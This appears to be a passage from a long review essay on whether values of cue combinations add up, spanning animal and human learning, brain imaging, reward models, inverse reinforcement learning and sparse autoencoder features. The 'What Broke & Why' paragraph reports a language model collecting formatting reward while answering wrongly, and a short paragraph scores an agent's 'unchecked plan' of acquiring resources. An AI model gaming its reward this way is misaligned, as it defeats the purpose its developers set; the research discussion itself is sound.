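*Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* explains that in the psychologist John Pearce's theory, each distinct pattern of cues an animal meets becomes a unit, and only these units acquire strength. Cue A alone, cue B alone and the two together (AB) are three units, and the cues within AB have no separate strengths of their own. The animal's expectation for a pattern is that pattern's own strength plus a share of the strength of every similar pattern.

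The share is the proportion of the first pattern's cues that occur in the second, multiplied by the proportion of the second's cues that occur in the first. All of A's cues are in AB and half of AB's cues are in A, so their similarity is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. A and B have no cues in common, so their similarity is 0. If the units for A and B each have strength a and the unit for AB has strength c, the animal expects a + c/2 from a single cue and a + c from the compound. Choosing a and c so that these expectations equal the rewards solves both tasks.

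| | Positive patterning | Negative patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-cue model: A and B each | 0 | 1 |
| Unique-cue model: the unique cue | 1 | −2 |
| Pearce's model: patterns A and B each | −1 | 2 |
| Pearce's model: pattern AB | 2 | −2 |

Both models end with the correct expectation for every combination, but they store different strengths. In positive patterning, the animal expects nothing when the light appears alone. In the unique-cue model, this is because the light has no strength. In Pearce's model, the light has a strength of −1, which offsets the expectation that generalizes to it from the compound.

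### Evidence that separates them

The two models agree once learning is complete, so researchers compare their predictions during training. One test is a three-cue version of negative patterning, in which any one cue signals the outcome, any two together also signal it, and all three together do not. If strengths add, people should expect the outcome more after a pair than after a single cue. Pearce's theory predicts the opposite for most of training. It treats a pair as 2/3 similar to the trio and a single cue as only 1/3 similar, so learning that no outcome follows the trio should lower expectations more for pairs than for single cues.

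*Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* reports such an experiment. Thirty-six people predicted over six blocks whether a medical symptom would appear. Each block showed every single cue and every pair once, and all three cues together four times. People learned to tell the trio from the rest (F(1, 35) = 49.72, p < .001). They also predicted the symptom more often after pairs than after single cues (F(1, 35) = 4.33, p < .05), as they would if they added the cues' strengths. The difference was small, but an earlier experiment with pictures of fruit had found the same pattern.

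Pigeons showed the opposite pattern in experiments that Edward Redhead and Pearce ran in the 1990s. The birds got food after A and after the pair BC, but not after ABC. They learned to tell A from ABC more easily than BC from ABC, which fits Pearce's theory and contradicts simple addition. Neither account therefore explains all the evidence. The type of stimulus may matter, because cues that blend into one another could encourage a learner to treat the compound as a single thing.

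### Forecasting the weather from two cues

Duncan, Doll and colleagues (2018), in *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, asked when people learn about combinations of cues and which brain regions are involved. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner predicted sun or rain from pairs of cues drawn from four, A to D, and completed 240 trials of each of two tasks.

| Pair | Inseparable task | Separable task |
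|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| D and B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D and C | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The remaining pairs, AD and BC, had a 0.5 chance of sun in both tasks. The interaction between swapping A for D and swapping B for C is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2 in the inseparable task and 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0 in the separable one. In the inseparable task, each cue alone went with sun half the time, so only the pair helped predict it. In the separable task, learning from either single cues or pairs worked.

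Duncan and colleagues fitted a learning model that kept separate values for the pairs and the single cues, and measured how well each set explained a person's choices. In the inseparable task, 25 of the 26 people relied more on the pairs. In the separable task about half did, even though the instructions had told them to use the single cues. Which set people relied on didn't affect their accuracy, and a person's style in one task didn't predict their style in the other (r = 0.07). People who learn about combinations unnecessarily are therefore probably responding to something in the task rather than expressing a fixed trait.

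In brain scans from both tasks, the more a person relied on pairs, the more closely activity at the front of the hippocampus, a region important for memory of events, followed choices based on pair values. People who relied more on pairs also had stronger coupling between the hippocampus and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward. Within individuals, the link between hippocampal activity and pair-based choices was weaker. It was barely significant in the separable task (p = 0.05) and not significant in the inseparable one (p = 0.15), where combinations mattered most. These are correlations from 26 people, so they only suggest that the hippocampus supplies the combinations whose values the rest of the system learns.

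### A cue that helps in one pair and hurts in another

*Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning* (Ballard, Wagner and McClure, 2019) used a harder structure taken from research on rats. A target appeared on 70% of trials after the pair AB or after C alone, and on 30% of trials after AC or B alone. The cues were pictures of a face, a house and a body part, and each picture went with the target half the time overall. Adding A to B raised the chance of a target by 40 percentage points and adding A to C lowered it by 40, so no sum of separate values could match all four probabilities.

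People earned 25 cents if they pressed a button quickly enough after a target appeared, so it helped to anticipate the target. They were faster after the pair AB and the single picture C, so they had learned something about the combinations. But a model with a separate value for every stimulus predicted their reaction times only marginally better than one with values for the single pictures. The best model was a mixture in which learning about one stimulus spread to others that shared a picture with it. On average, 44% of each update spread this way.

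That figure is close to the 1/2 that Pearce's formula gives for a pair and one of its members, but the formula gives only 1/4 for AB and AC. Ballard and colleagues also didn't set out to test Pearce's theory. They attribute the mixture to two systems that learn at the same time, with the hippocampus supplying whole combinations and the sensory cortex supplying single features.

Scans of 32 people support the claim about the hippocampus. In four cortical regions, stimuli that shared a picture produced more similar activity than stimuli that didn't. The hippocampus showed no such increase, and its response to a pair didn't reliably resemble its responses to the separate pictures. Error signals in the striatum, the larger structure that contains the nucleus accumbens, reflected both kinds of learning. Ballard and colleagues also expected people with more distinct hippocampal patterns to rely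 more on combinations in their behaviour, but they found no such relation. Runs with more hippocampal activity overall did show more learning about combinations.

Studies of brain damage test more directly whether learning about combinations needs the hippocampus, and their results are mixed. Robert Sutherland and Jerry Rudy proposed in 1989 that it does, and Sutherland (2026), in *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, counts work on such associations among his group's most important contributions. Later studies of rats gave inconsistent results when the combinations didn't involve places, and some researchers concluded that only spatial combinations need the hippocampus. Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, found that patients with hippocampal damage had trouble learning both kinds.

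Albasser, Dumont and colleagues (2013), in *Association rules for rat spatial learning*, trained rats to dig in one material when one cue was present and in another when a different cue was present. Rats with extensive hippocampal damage could still tell the materials apart, and two locations apart, but the damage affected only some versions of the combined task. The hippocampus may be one of several places where the brain can represent a combination as a unit.

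### What people will pay for two things at once

A rat in a patterning task learns the value of a compound from repeated rewards, but a shopper offered a mug and a bag of crisps has probably never had that pair before. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, studied how people value such bundles. Fourteen people came in on three days and each day stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $20, for 20 foods and household goods and for all 210 pairs of them, including two of the same item. Anyone whose bid was at least as high as a price drawn at random afterwards got the item and paid that price instead of their bid, so people did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to them.

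The bids were subadditive. The average bid was $3.34 for one food and $5.96 for a pair of foods, which is $0.72 less than twice the single bid. The shortfall was larger for pairs of non-food goods, which drew an average bid of $4.92, against $6.60 for twice the single bid. Cross and colleagues fitted a straight line in which a bundle is worth $0.83 plus 73 cents for every dollar its items are worth separately. On this line, a bundle of two $3 items is worth $5.21 and a bundle of two $8 items is worth $12.51. The slope was lowest, at 0.61, for two of the same item, as one would expect if a second umbrella is less useful than the first.

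The fitted line puts a bundle's value above the sum of its parts when their combined value is below about $3.07, so the fitted values are subadditive only above that point. Random error in the bids for single items would flatten the slope by itself, but it would not lower the average bid for a bundle, and those averages also show the discount. A curved model, in which the discount grows with the value of the items, fitted better than the line.

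These results don't show that complements are rare in ordinary life. Cross and colleagues mention left and right shoes, which are worth little apart. But their experiment paired shop goods at random, and such pairs are seldom complements. A few pairs could be strongly superadditive and barely change the average discount estimated by a regression over all bundles.

### The same regions on a different scale

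The same people then chose, in the scanner, between each item or bundle and a sum of money. Cross and colleagues found no region that responded only to the value of bundles or only to the value of single items. They also trained a program to predict bids from brain activity. In five areas of the prefrontal cortex, training it on single-item trials let it predict bids for bundles, and training it on bundle trials let it predict bids for single items.

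But in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that many studies link to value, activity changed less per dollar for bundles than for single items. The two kinds of trial came in random order, so the scale must have adjusted immediately. The likely reason is that neurons can fire only within a limited range, and bundles cover a wider range of values than single items.

Interactions are hard to measure from brain activity because its scale can differ between single items and bundles. Suppose activity rises by 1 unit per dollar for single items and by half a unit per dollar for bundles. Two $4 items that are worth exactly $8 together would produce responses of 4 and 4 separately and 4 as a bundle. Treating those responses as values would give an interaction of 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, even though the person values the items additively. Before looking for interactions in a brain,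 or in a network whose activity is rescaled in a similar way, researchers have to establish that the scale stays the same when items are added.

### When damage spares the sum and spoils the whole

Studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe suggest that the brain may handle sums and combinations differently. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews several of these studies. When the patients judged political candidates, they gave less weight than other people to how competent a candidate looked, but normal weight to attractiveness. When they judged paintings, they neglected emotionality but used simpler visual properties such as balance. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that the neglected qualities have to be assembled from several observations. For instance, to see that a painting is sad, a viewer may have to combine a figure's expression with the scene around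 it.

Gabriel Pelletier and Lesley Fellows tested this idea with fribbles, which are computer-drawn objects, each with a body and four appendages, that people have no prior feelings about. They compared 12 patients who had this damage with 12 who had frontal damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people. In one condition, each appendage had its own price, and a fribble was worth the sum. In the other, only a particular pair of appendages had a price. The patients with this damage chose well between fribbles when the prices added up, but worse than the other groups when the price depended on the pair. They had learned the prices as well as the others beforehand, which suggests that the damage affected their use of what they had learned.

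Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021), in *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, then scanned 42 healthy people while they bid on fribbles. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value when the value belonged to a pair of appendages, but not when it was the sum of the individual appendages' values. Pelletier and colleagues suggest that adding up prices resembles arithmetic, while recalling the price of a combination depends more on memory. In their preregistered hypotheses, they expected the signal when the object appeared, but it came later, when people entered their bids.

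These results seem to conflict with many earlier studies that found signals in this region for the summed value of several attributes. Pelletier and colleagues answer that people in those studies may have valued the options partly as wholes, since people can value everyday objects either as wholes or by summing their attributes. That is possible, but this kind of explanation can account for almost any value signal found there. The lesion results are stronger evidence because they show what people can still do without the region.

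### Where the eyes go

People also look at options differently depending on whether they evaluate the parts together or separately. Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, taught 39 people the prices of fribbles and tracked their eyes while they chose between two. In the configural condition, the price depended on the combination of an upper part (A, B or C) and a lower part (x, y or z).

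| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | $42 | not used |
| B | not used | $14 | $35 |
| C | $28 | not used | $21 |

No set of fixed prices for the separate parts can produce this table. Going from x to y adds $35 with A, going from y to z adds $21 with B, and going from z to x adds $7 with C. If the parts had fixed prices, these changes would add up to zero because they start and end at x, but they add up to $63.

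People looked back and forth between the two objects more often when prices were sums (1.95 times per choice) than when the price belonged to the combination (1.33). This makes sense, because the difference between two sums is the difference between the upper parts plus the difference between the lower parts, so a person can compare the parts one pair at a time. When the price belonged to the combination, people looked back and forth more between the parts of one object, after adjusting for the shorter time they took. They also chose the object they had looked at last more often (76% of choices against 68%).

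Choices between sums took 3.8 seconds on average and choices between combinations 3.2 seconds, which fits the idea that people work out a sum on the spot and retrieve the value of a combination. In the weather task, however, people who relied on combinations took longer than those who relied on single cues, about 1.16 seconds against 1.01. This is probably because the tasks differed in how much people had to add. Someone forecasting from single cues could use just one informative cue, whereas Ryan-Lortie and colleagues analysed only choices that required both parts of both fribbles. When one part was enough, choices between sums took only 2.7 seconds. Response time therefore reflects how much work a valuation takes, and is poor evidence by itself for which method the brain used.

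### Stored values and values worked out on demand

People evidently can store values for combinations, since they could not otherwise choose well in the inseparable weather task or from the table of fribble prices. They can also value combinations they have never met. On the first day of the bundle experiment, people priced 210 pairs with no past rewards for those pairs to draw on. Vaidya and Fellows write that the values of complex options are "not so much carefully calculated as cobbled together", and they cite work that implicates the hippocampus and the medial frontal cortex in valuing new combinations of foods. Ballard and colleagues note that in the food task, unlike in their own, the hippocampal response to a combination carried information about its ingredients. They suggest that whether the hippocampus keeps experiences apart or joins them may depend on the demands of the task.

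The brain could store the value of the combination AB as a whole, or it could store a joint term, a correction that it adds to the values of A and B. Both would produce the same choices until the value of A or B changed.

In the earlier retraining example, lowering the value of acquiring resources alone from 0 to −3 took the unchecked plan from 10 to 7. That holds for an agent that stores a correction, like a unique cue. If the agent learns as Pearce's theory describes, half of the change carries over and the plan is worth 8.5. With the 44% spread that Ballard and colleagues estimated for people, it would be worth about 8.7. If the agent stores the combination as a separate entry with no spread, the plan stays at 10. Before the retraining, all of these agents would have given the same four scores and the same joint term.

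## Reward models and learned reward functions tested for joint effects

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores as the reward to train the language model further. Researchers can test a reward model for joint effects more easily than they can test an animal or a person, because they can edit an answer and score it again as often as they like. They can also examine the numbers inside the network that produce the score.

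### From an answer to one number

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number r. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the standard training. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred, and training adjusts the network to reduce

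−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The difference between two answers' scores therefore acts as the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so whether two traits interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in points or probabilities. Suppose two traits each add 2 points to any answer. Against a rival that scores 0, an answer with neither trait wins 50% of the time, an answer with one wins 88%, and an answer with both wins 98%. The interaction is 0 in points, but in win rates it is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. Win rates alone can therefore show an interaction between traits even when the reward model simply adds their effects.

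The last layer computes r = w · h + b, where h is a list of several thousand numbers that the rest of the network computes from the prompt and answer, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. *IR³* (2026) points out that any decomposition of h into a sum therefore also decomposes the reward into a sum. Its method splits h into sparse autoencoder features and gives each one a fixed weight on a "scorecard". *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or removes such features in groups to test whether they combine additively elsewhere in a language model.

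A reward that is additive in the entries of h can still be non-additive in the traits of the text. Suppose one entry is 1 when an answer is both correct and neatly formatted and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 10. The reward is linear in that entry, but correctness and formatting add 10 only when both are present, as in the both-needed game. The nonlinear layers before the last one can build such an entry, just as a brain in Byrnes's theory can form a concept for a combination.

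### Additive shares and causal effects

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, splits the reward among parts of the network. Each of the 32 layers in the models tested has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, whose final value is h. The reward is therefore exactly the sum of a starting term, a share from each of the 64 blocks, and the constant b.

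Nadaf applied this to two open models. Skywork-Reward outputs one score, while ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. Each model scored about 695 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last feed-forward block had one of the ten largest shares in at least 96% of pairs in both models.

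Nadaf tested whether blocks with a large share also have a large causal effect by running the network on the preferred answer, replacing one block's output with its output for the other answer, and measuring the change in reward. The rank correlation between share and effect across the 64 blocks averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest share, 5.60 reward points, but replacing its output had almost no effect on the reward. The largest effect, 30.31 points, came from the first feed-forward block, whose share was unremarkable. The averages cover only three pairs per model. Three of the six correlations differed significantly from zero, all of them negative.

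Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other paths through the network can make up for a missing late block but not for a missing early one. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because no later block reads its output. Apart from a normalisation step, that output goes straight into the sum, so replacing it should change the reward by the difference between the block's shares in the two answers. The block could have a share of 5.60 and almost no effect when replaced if it adds about the same amount to both answers. The two measurements would then differ because the share compares the block's output with zero, while the replacement compares it with the output for the other answer.

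The large effects of early blocks don't require any nonlinearity. Suppose block 1 outputs 1, block 2 outputs ten times whatever block 1 outputs, and the reward is their sum, 11. The blocks' shares of the reward are 1 and 10, but removing block 1 lowers the reward by 11 and removing block 2 lowers it by 10, so the ranking reverses. If we treat the blocks as the ingredients, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(both) = 11, which gives a joint term of 10. This interaction arises because block 1 feeds block 2, so it isn't evidence that two traits of an answer interact. Nadaf replaced only one block at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure interactions between blocks either.

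In another experiment, which comes closer to testing concepts, Nadaf extracted directions in the network for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and added different amounts of each to the running total. In Skywork, the reward rose almost linearly with the amount added, by about 1 point per unit for agreement. This doesn't show that the concepts combine additively, because 10 × r × e is also linear in r for any fixed e, and all of it is interaction. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and w. That is what one would expect if the added direction reached the last layer almost unchanged, in which case the experiment mostly tested the one layer that is linear by design.

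### A trait that has to pass in both directions

Researchers can test a reward model without examining its internals by editing the answers it scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The explainer proposes traits that only the higher-scored answer has, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". A second language model adds a proposed trait to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation succeeds only if adding the trait raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer successful explanations to an equal number of unsuccessful ones.

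They don't discuss traits that matter only together, but it is easy to work out how the rule treats them. Suppose a reward model gives 10 to an answer that contains an exact figure and cites a source, and 0 to any other answer. If two answers get different scores, the higher-scored one has both traits.

| Lower-scored answer has | Adding the figure | Removing the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
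| neither | 0 → 0, fails | 10 → 0, passes | figure rejected, and source too |
| only the source | 0 → 10, passes | 10 → 0, passes | figure accepted |
| only the figure | not tested | not tested | source accepted |

Some cells are marked "not tested" because He and colleagues discard any trait that both answers share before editing. The explanation for the same reward model can therefore be no single trait, the figure, or the source, depending on the lower-scored answer, which serves as the baseline. When that answer has neither trait, the two edits give the same results as adding and removing a concept did for R and E.

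In that first case, the explanation "gives an exact figure" can also end up among the unsuccessful ones that the explainer learns to avoid, even though the reward model responds to exact figures. "Cites a source for an exact figure" would pass in both directions, but He and colleagues ask for atomic explanations that each describe one behaviour, which discourages the explainer from naming combinations.

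If the two traits are substitutes, as in the either-suffices game, the pattern reverses. The figure passes when one trait is added to an answer with neither, but fails when one trait is removed from an answer with both.

The published success rates allow a rough count of these one-sided cases. For the reward model FsfairX, one trained explainer's explanations passed when the trait was added in 65.3% of cases, when it was removed in 58.6%, and in both tests in 48.4%. So 17% passed only when the trait was added, as would happen with traits that can substitute for each other, and 10% passed only when it was removed, as would happen with traits that have an effect only alongside others. Imperfect editing could produce the same failures, so these figures don't show how common either kind of trait is. Training the explainer on the outcomes of the edits raised the share that passed both tests from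 32.3% to 48.4% but left the share that passed only on removal at 10%.

The test already collects what one would need to measure the interaction. Write L for the lower-scored answer's score, L⁺ for its score with the trait added, H for the higher-scored answer's score and H⁻ for its score with the trait removed. If the edits change nothing else,

(H − H⁻) − (L⁺ − L)

is the interaction between the trait and everything else that distinguishes the two answers. In the first row of the table it is 10 − 0 = 10. Keeping only whether each edit succeeded throws this number away.

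Single-trait explanations are still useful for finding faults. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the explainer found six suspicious preferences, including one for padding and one for more assertive wording. He et al. retrained the model on pairs whose worse answer had one of these traits added, and its accuracy on a benchmark of tricks that exploit reward models rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the extra data accounts for more of the gain than the traits do. Because the new pairs show the traits only in the worse answer, they teach the model that the traits can't make up for a bad answer, but not how the traits should affect the score of a good one.

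### Wanted and unwanted interactions

Designers sometimes want a joint term. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a model that learned to collect points for formatting while getting problems wrong, because the hand-written reward scored format separately. The fix was to multiply instead of add, so that format earns points only when the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good format 0.2. A well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.2 under the additive rule and 0 under the multiplicative one, where the 0.2 for format becomes a joint term of correctness and format. The test by He and colleagues would then reject format as an explanation whenever the lower-scored answer was wrong, even though the reward works as intended.

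Measurements of interactions in learned scorers are scarce. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, report one for a language model that acts as a judge by scoring texts on instruction. They had it score 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles while they asked it to give more or less weight to two properties at once, such as length and formality. Six properties make 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of instructions:

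interaction = (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋)/4,

where s₊₋ is the score when the judge gives more weight to the first property and less to the second. The typical size of this interaction was 0.30 times that of a single property's main effect with mildly worded instructions and 0.34 times with standard wording. An instruction's effect was thus typically about a third larger or smaller depending on the other instruction. Yamamoto and Kuroki compared repeated runs to remove random variation from these estimates.

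The experiment changed the judge's instructions but not the summaries, so it doesn't show whether length and formality interact in the texts. The interaction could also arise when the judge turns two instructions into a set of priorities, before it scores anything.

When the judge scored all 16 summaries of an article at once, changing their order changed the scores. A fixed bonus or penalty for each position accounted for only 2.7% of this variation, and 93% was interaction between the order and the summary. Subtracting an average "position bias" from each score would therefore correct very little.

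### Subtracting the best additive surface

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to people walking around a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. The reward for standing at a spot depends on the spot's distance to each exhibit and its two coordinates, which makes 15 features in total.

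To test for joint effects, they compute the learned reward over a grid of two of these distances, holding the other features at their median values. They then subtract the best-fitting additive surface, which is the overall mean plus an effect for each row and an effect for each column. The remainder is the part that no sum of separate effects can explain.

The scores for R and E are 0 with neither concept, 0 with either alone and 10 with both, so their mean is 2.5. In the best additive fit, each concept adds 2.5 to the mean when present and subtracts 2.5 when absent. The fit therefore predicts −2.5 for neither concept, 2.5 for each alone and 7.5 for both, leaving residuals of +2.5, −2.5 and +2.5. With two levels per concept, the residual is always a quarter of the interaction in size.

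Rusu and colleagues also compute a single number for each pair of exhibits, the mixed second difference

R(0.9, 0.9) − R(0.9, 0.1) − R(0.1, 0.9) + R(0.1, 0.1),

where 0.1 means near an exhibit and 0.9 far from it. This is the familiar four-term interaction, with "far" and "near" in place of "absent" and "present". It uses only the corners of the grid, so it can be zero while the residual inside the grid is not.

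Of the several kinds of reward function compared, only the hyperbolic ones left a visible residual. Two of the others, the classic and Euclidean models, could not have left one because they are additive by construction, regardless of what the visitors do. The classic model is a weighted sum of the features. In the Euclidean model, the reward falls with the squared distance between the features and a learned target, and squared distance in ordinary space is a sum of one term per feature. The hyperbolic models measure the distance in a curved space, where the formula puts all the features inside one nonlinear function, so the features have a joint effect for almost any parameter setting.

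The neural network is the informative case because it could have learned either an additive reward or a joint one. Its residual was flat, but the network had 1,601 parameters and only 18 recorded walks to learn from, so the flat residual is weak evidence that the visitors' real preferences were additive.

Rusu and colleagues checked the hyperbolic models' couplings against behaviour. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they measured whether visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other, and compared this with the pair's mixed second difference. The correlation was 0.52 for the hyperbolic model that best predicted the walks. It remained significant after they corrected for the overlap between pairs (p = 0.003) and after they controlled for the distance between exhibits. The neural network's correlation was 0.21 and not significant. The classic and Euclidean models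 had correlations of −0.07 and 0.08, which can only reflect rounding error because their mixed second differences are exactly zero.

So the couplings do follow something in the visitors' behaviour, although Rusu and colleagues inferred the rewards from the same kind of data. It is less certain how much the couplings reveal about particular pairs, because none of the hyperbolic model's 15 parameters belongs to a pair. The same parameters determine both the separate effects of the exhibits and all 78 couplings, which may be why each of the eight strongest couplings involves exhibit 3 or exhibit 12. The grid also includes impossible positions, such as next to two exhibits on opposite sides of a room, where the reward is an extrapolation.

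Their other test used a simulated grid world, where the true reward is known and has a large joint term. A square earns −1 near an object of one colour, 0 near an object of a second colour and +1 near both, so the interaction is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2. The hyperbolic models led to better decisions there than the others, most clearly when the grid was crowded. That supports using a model class that allows joint effects where they exist. But Rusu and colleagues ran the residual test only on the museum rewards, so they didn't check whether it recovers an interaction of known size.

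### Value functions that are additive by design

Instead of testing a value function for interactions afterwards, its designers can decide in advance which ones it may contain. Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions*, did this with data from 67 patients recovering from spine surgery. Phones recorded the patients' movements, and each day the patients rated their pain from 0 to 10. The reward was the negative of the pain score. The action was to walk either more or less than the patient's typical number of steps before surgery. For each action, the value is

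g(x) + f₁(s₁, x) + f₂(s₂, x) + …,

where x is one feature that the analyst picks out, such as age or days since surgery, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the others. Each g and f can be any smooth curve or surface, so the model is more flexible than a weighted sum.

A doctor can plot every term, which a neural network of the same accuracy would not directly allow. Walking more than before surgery went with less long-term pain, and the difference was greatest in the first days after the operation. In the plan the method recommended, the benefit was also greater for younger patients. These are associations in observational data, and Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues suspect that one trend, at travel distances above 150 km a day, comes from a few patients who travelled far because they felt little pain.

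The model can represent only interactions that involve x. With nine features, that covers eight of the 36 possible pairs and no larger sets. If age and walking pace matter jointly, the model with days since surgery as x has no term for their interaction and may spread its effect over other terms. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of four choices of x, and the four models divide the same patients' outcomes differently.

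The choice of x also affects accuracy. In a simulation, the method beat several neural networks when x was the feature that explained most of the reward. With either of two other features as x, it did about as well as the networks on a small data set and worse on a large one. The simulated reward was the sum of two terms, each depending on a single feature, so the simulation doesn't test how the method performs when the reward includes a joint effect that its formula leaves out.

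Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues call each surface f in the formula a joint effect, but f also contains the separate effect of its own feature. If pain rose with time spent at home by the same amount at every age, the surface for age and time at home would still slope. To find out whether the two features interact, a reader would have to subtract the best additive surface from the plot and see what remained.

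## Language-model features removed in groups

Tests of reward models usually start from traits that someone has already named, such as length or a cited source. Researchers can also look for candidate concepts in the numbers a network computes.

As a language model processes a text, each layer holds a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This list is the activation. A single entry rarely matches a recognisable concept, because the network seems to store more concepts than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull these concepts apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

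activation ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, zᵢ is zero for most features. A dictionary for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, might contain 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. People name features by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature might be active on "coffee" and "tea", another on "surgery" and "repair".

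The activation is additive in these features, apart from a reconstruction error. The model's output may not be, because the later layers are nonlinear, so two features could matter only together. Developers train the autoencoder to reproduce activations, not to make the output additive, so its features are chosen independently of the output. Byrnes's linear claim about valence requires features chosen this way, which nobody can yet supply for a brain.

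### Keeping and removing sixteen features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala measured how well the separate effects of features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the activation at one layer and one token and picked the 16 most active features. They then chose a subset S of the 16 to keep, subtracted the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the others, and ran the rest of the model on the altered activation. They left the rest of the activation as it was, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so keeping all 16 features left the activation unchanged.

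They scored the output with a single number. When the model had to choose a verb form, the score was how much more strongly it favoured the correct form than the wrong one, measured before the model converted its outputs into probabilities. Other behaviours included copying a repeated name, choosing "he" or "she", recalling a fact and comparing two numbers. The score defines a subset value v(S), whose baseline is the activation without any of the 16 contributions.

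Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them for each prompt, keeping each feature with probability 1/2. They fit an additive model, with a constant and one weight per feature, to 256 of the sampled subsets and tested its predictions on the other 128.

### The additivity residual

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in v(S) across subsets that the best additive model leaves unexplained. A residual of 0.05 means that the separate effects account for 95% of the variation. Ma and colleagues also define residuals for models that include interactions among pairs and larger sets.

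Their main theorem says where the residual comes from. If each feature is kept or removed independently, the residual is exactly the share of the variation that comes from interactions. For a keeping probability of 1/2, each set B of two or more features contributes

(average interaction of B)² / 4^|B|,

where the average runs over all backgrounds with equal weight, as in the Banzhaf interaction index. The sum of these contributions, divided by the variance of v(S), is the residual.

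In the both-needed game, where R and E score 10 together and 0 otherwise, the interaction contributes 10²/16 = 6.25 of the four scores' variance of 18.75, so the residual is 1/3. The residual is also 1/3 in the either-suffices game, because the interaction differs only in sign and is squared. It is 0 in the five-each game. The table of likes and dislikes about an enemy's defeat has a residual of 1, since no weights on the four separate concepts explain any of the variance in its scores.

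A second theorem limits how badly the best additive model can rank subsets. Across all pairs of subsets, the pairs it puts in the wrong order account for a share of the total squared difference in score that is no larger than the residual. A small residual therefore guarantees that the model rarely reverses a large difference, though it can reverse many small ones.

### Mostly additive, in every model tested

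The median residual across prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. A measured residual can't be negative, so a positive median alone means little. When Ma and colleagues replaced the rest of the network with a linear formula as a control, the residual fell below one part in a trillion, so the positive values reflect nonlinearity in the models rather than a flaw in the measurement.

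Most of the residuals were small. For six behaviours at one later layer in each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), the median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Features in earlier layers combined less additively. When Llama compared numbers, the median was 0.32 at layer 8, close to the residual of the both-needed game, but 0.056 at layer 21.

Fewer nonlinear steps remain after a later layer, which probably explains part of this difference. The size of the change also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, as one would expect, because smooth functions are closer to linear over shorter distances.

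### The same activations in other coordinates

Additivity depends on the vocabulary, as in the party example with Ann and Bob, so the small residuals could come from the part of the activation that the 16 features occupy rather than from the features themselves. To check this, Ma and colleagues randomly mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total, then kept and removed the new contributions in the same way. The altered activations have the same average and spread as before, so the mixing doesn't simply push the model further from its normal state.

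The learned features had a lower median residual than the random mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.0218 for the learned features and 0.1196 for the random mixtures. The advantage was sometimes tiny, as in comparing numbers in Mistral, where the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656 and the learned features did better on only 54% of prompts.

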